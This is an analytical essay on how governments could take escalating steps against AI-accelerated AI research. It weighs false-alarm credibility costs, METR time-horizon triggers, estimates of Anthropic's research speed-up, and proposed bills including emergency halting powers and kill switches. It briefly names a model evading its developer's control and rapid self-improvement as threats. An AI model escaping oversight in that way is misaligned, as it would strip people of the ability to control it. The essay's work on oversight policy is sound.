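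The state laws are the most settled part. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with a similar law in Illinois, and all three rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. The White House accord is looser. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

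The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a step against acceleration itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the act would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. The moratorium would go further, at least in California. *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026) says it is part of a package that also includes emergency shutdown plans.

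### What could trigger a rung

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes one measure that could be used to trigger government action. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A government could decide in advance to take a step when the horizon reached, say, 160 hours, or about a month of work. On that trend, this would happen around August 2027.

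Such fast growth makes some measurement errors less serious. If the true horizon were only half the measured one, the trigger would go off 3.6 months early, and the step would soon be needed anyway. This holds only if the trend continues and a long horizon means that AI can speed up research.

When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If research depends on the kind of judgement needed to design useful tests, time horizons on checkable tasks could keep growing while acceleration stalled. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, so whether AI is improving "twice as fast" depends partly on the test.

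Companies also set their own thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether one has been crossed. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

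That review was part of a larger assessment of the acceleration, for which METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. A government that had promised to act when the pace of progress doubled couldn't have known whether the pace had doubled.

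It would also have had to decide whose work counted. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused that share of the extra 0.9, it alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that regulators have not yet settled what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

### Three ways a rung can look unnecessary

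Suppose a government had limited capability growth at Anthropic in November 2026 because of METR's estimate. People could later call the limit unnecessary for different reasons.

Officials might have *misread the trigger*. If better data showed that progress had sped up by only 10%, the early step would have been a plain false alarm. The closest comparison is Carnation's sirens, though an honest measurement error is easier to forgive than repeated malfunctions.

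Another possibility is *acceleration without harm*, in which progress did double but nothing terrible followed. This resembles a hospital alarm that gives a correct reading but needs no action. Whether people called it a false alarm would depend on whether officials had predicted disaster or had said only, correctly, that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's view of the July models fits this case, since METR thought the threshold might have been crossed while the risk was still low.

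Finally, the early step might have *helped prevent the harm* and so seemed unneeded, a prevention paradox that also followed the year-2000 computer repairs. The government would then have been right to act, but it could still lose credibility.

If a year passed without harm after a government limited AI acceleration, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the limit had worked or the acceleration would have been harmless anyway. Supporters would credit the limit, and opponents would say there had never been any danger. The best evidence would come from a company or country that the limit didn't cover. If it accelerated freely and did no harm, the limit was probably unneeded. But to get this evidence, a government has to leave somebody out, and whoever it leaves out could cause the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

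### How far the hazard evidence carries over

| | Hazard warnings | A rung against AI acceleration | Does the evidence carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply? | Residents, nurses, pilots | A few large companies | Poorly |
| Is compliance voluntary? | Usually | Under the accord, but not under the laws and bills | Only to voluntary rungs |
| How often do alarms come? | From many an hour to one in several years | Perhaps a few ever | From tsunamis and pandemics, but not from hospitals |
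| Do people learn the truth? | Usually within hours or days | Perhaps after years, perhaps never | Poorly |
| What does compliance cost? | From a short walk to several days away from home | From some paperwork to months of delayed research | Partly, for the cheapest rungs |
| Does the warner gain? | Rarely | Companies and politicians might | Mainly from the 2009 pandemic |

Losing one AI company's cooperation could be more dangerous than having a few residents ignore an evacuation order. If 1% of a town stops evacuating, the other 99% are as safe as before. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, and the one that stopped cooperating might be the one where the danger arose.

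Today's voluntary accord most resembles a hazard warning, because a company that thinks the government has cried wolf can do less next time. In an open letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) objects that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Under a binding law, a company that had lost all faith in the government would still have to comply or face penalties, though the government would lose credibility elsewhere.

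An unneeded step could lose a government support in the legislature, which has to vote for the next step. The 1976 swine flu campaign led some senators to scoff at the next flu programme. AI politics seems more volatile than flu politics. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a swing from early enthusiasm for licensing powerful models to a federal government that opposed state AI laws out of concern about overregulation. By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. A government that lost support over one unneeded step might regain it within a few years, for reasons unrelated to its record.

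Years of warnings about AI haven't put off everyone in Congress. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) writes that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, and he went on to sponsor the MONITOR Act. But he is only one senator, and an early step that delayed real products would annoy more people than a warning does.

An unneeded early step could also affect later court cases. Households rarely sue over an unneeded tornado warning, but an AI company can lose a great deal from a delayed model and can afford lawyers. The SAFE AI Act would give the government civil penalties and emergency powers with due process, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A judge who had seen the last emergency turn out to be a false alarm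 might ask for stronger evidence of the next one. None of the hazard studies measures anything like this.

Losing companies' cooperation could do the most damage, because officials need company data to know when to act. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared a private risk report and internal data and let staff give interviews. A company that expected its data to trigger an unneeded limit would have good reason to share less. The false alarm would then make it harder for officials to tell whether the next trigger had been met, as well as harder to act on it.

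A government that acted on one AI company's warning against another would also invite suspicion that it was serving that company, as people suspected the WHO of serving drug companies after 2009. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for AI legislation that would bind both his own company and its competitors. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill puts the company's business interests first. The suspicion doesn't fit every warning from inside the industry. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, report that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, even though slowing it could reduce the value of their own shares.

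### A cheap rung and an expensive one

The formula that adds lost credibility to the cost-loss threshold becomes simpler when everyone has to comply. Let *C* be the cost of the rung, *L* the loss it would avoid, and *K* the credibility cost of one false alarm. The rung is worth taking when the probability of the danger is above

(*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K*)

In this example, *L* is 100 and *K* is 1. *K* could be 1 if a false alarm makes the government one percentage point less likely to get the next rung adopted, and one real danger is expected before people forget the false alarm.

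| | Cheap rung | Expensive rung |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the rung | 0.1 | 10 |
| Threshold if false alarms cost no credibility | 0.1% | 10% |
| Threshold if each false alarm costs 1 | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| False alarms worth accepting per real danger, without the credibility cost | 999 | 9 |
| False alarms worth accepting per real danger, with the credibility cost | 91 | 8 |

Counting lost credibility raises the probability of danger needed to justify the cheap step elevenfold, but raises it by less than a tenth for the expensive step. Cheap steps are the most sensitive to lost credibility because little else counts against them. In percentage points, though, both thresholds rise by about one. Someone who puts the danger at 5% should still take the cheap step and refuse the expensive one, whether or not lost credibility is counted.

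A larger loss of credibility would have a larger effect. If *K* were 10, the thresholds would be about 9% and 18%, and the same person should refuse both.

The example also assumes that both steps would avoid the whole loss, which overstates the value of incident reports because they don't stop a dangerous model by themselves. If reports avoided a loss of only 5, while a false alarm still cost 1, the threshold would be 18% instead of 2%. Reports may be worth more than that because they help officials decide whether to take the next step.

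This changes if a false alarm also damages credibility less when the rung is cheap. Suppose the credibility loss is always a tenth of the rung's cost, so that it is 0.01 for the cheap rung and 1 for the expensive one. The cheap rung's threshold then rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%, and officials can almost ignore credibility when deciding whether to take it.

People plausibly resent an unneeded reporting rule much less than an unneeded halt, and many would never hear of the rule. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 imposed little burden, and there is little sign that anyone trusts the company less because they may have been premature. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 also imposed little burden, but critics still bring it up seven years later. People may remember alarming headlines more than the burden of the step itself. Researchers could test this by telling people about an early step that proved unneeded,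 varying how burdensome it was and how alarming the announcement was, and asking whether they would support the next step.

### Designing a rung that might prove unneeded

In experiments, stated probabilities helped people make better decisions, but they also helped people see when advice wasn't worth following. If a government announces a 3% chance of disaster, its opponents can point out that there is a 97% chance of no disaster. The government could do better by giving separate probabilities for acceleration and for harm. For example, it might say that there is a 60% chance that AI has doubled the pace of research and, if so, a 5% chance that this leads to serious harm, which makes 3% overall. If acceleration then came without harm, nobody could fairly say that the government had been wrong about the acceleration. However, these probabilities would be largely guesswork, whereas weather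 forecasters can check theirs against thousands of past storms.

*Published triggers* would address the suspicion that officials acted for political reasons. They would also have helped in 1976, when nobody had said what evidence would stop the swine flu programme. But the argument over Anthropic's factor of two shows that a number alone isn't enough. The rule would have to specify the test, who runs it, and whether an estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 counts as a doubling. Companies might also try to keep their results just below the threshold.

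A government can avoid most false alarms by setting the trigger for action very late. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let officials block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so acceleration alone would not be enough, however fast it was.

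Expiry dates force officials to justify keeping a step in place, as they did for the alerts that replaced the colour-coded American terrorism warnings. But the danger from AI may grow before a step expires. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months, so a step with a six-month limit could lapse just when it was most needed. Setting a date for a compulsory review, with the evidence published, seems safer than letting the step end automatically.

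*Prompt step-downs* matter most for the rungs that do the most damage each week they stay in place. In Shingu, many people went home before officials lifted the tsunami warning. Companies can't walk away from a legal limit like that, but they can lobby, look for loopholes or move work abroad. Officials could step down one rung at a time, keeping the evaluators in place after lifting a limit on growth, so that they could more easily notice and correct the mistake if they had lifted it too early.

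*Explaining the step afterwards* would be hard. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. A government that had acted on that evidence couldn't have shown the public why. It could let an independent reviewer see everything and publish a verdict, but people would have to trust the reviewer.

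A published trigger with a stated end condition looks like the most useful of these designs. People can judge the decision against it even if the evidence stays secret, and it limits how long a mistake can last. This judgement is based on the hazard cases, since nobody has tried any of these designs on AI acceleration.

### The case against early rungs

Lost credibility may be a small part of the harm from an early rung. A limit on capability growth would also delay useful models, including ones that could help develop medicines. People who think the danger is a tenth as large as in the example above would set *L* at 10, and at that value the expensive rung would never be worth taking.

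American limits might also let Chinese companies catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that these limits would slow China too, because its companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Their argument holds only if Chinese progress depends on American progress, and it doesn't show that the American lead would survive.

An early step can do harm even if nobody ever calls it a false alarm. Hashim warns that passing a weak bill could prevent stronger regulation later, because legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem. An approval rule can also fail for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that such a rule would have real force only if CAISI could keep pace with every new frontier model. Otherwise CAISI would have to delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones without proper review, and either would damage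 its reputation.

The simplest objection to acting early is that the evidence improves with time. METR and Anthropic agree that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so a burdensome step that summer would probably have been unneeded. A government could take the less burdensome steps now and hold the others until the risk was clearer.

How long a government can wait before taking an early step depends on how fast the danger might grow. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, notes that in some economic models automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself, and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. Naive extrapolations often fail, and the same figures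 are consistent with a much smaller speed-up. But a government that waits for a conclusive measurement may get it only a few months before the step is needed, or too late.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. In that time, AI time horizons would double five times on the current trend, from 27 hours to about 860, or five months of full-time work. A law that Congress passed only after the trigger was met would therefore take effect far too late.

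Governments can avoid part of this problem by creating a power before they need it. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). An unused power can't turn out to be a false alarm, so it should do little harm to a government's credibility. Opponents can reasonably answer that officials who hold an emergency power will be tempted to use it, and that the United States never lowered its terrorism alert to blue or green.
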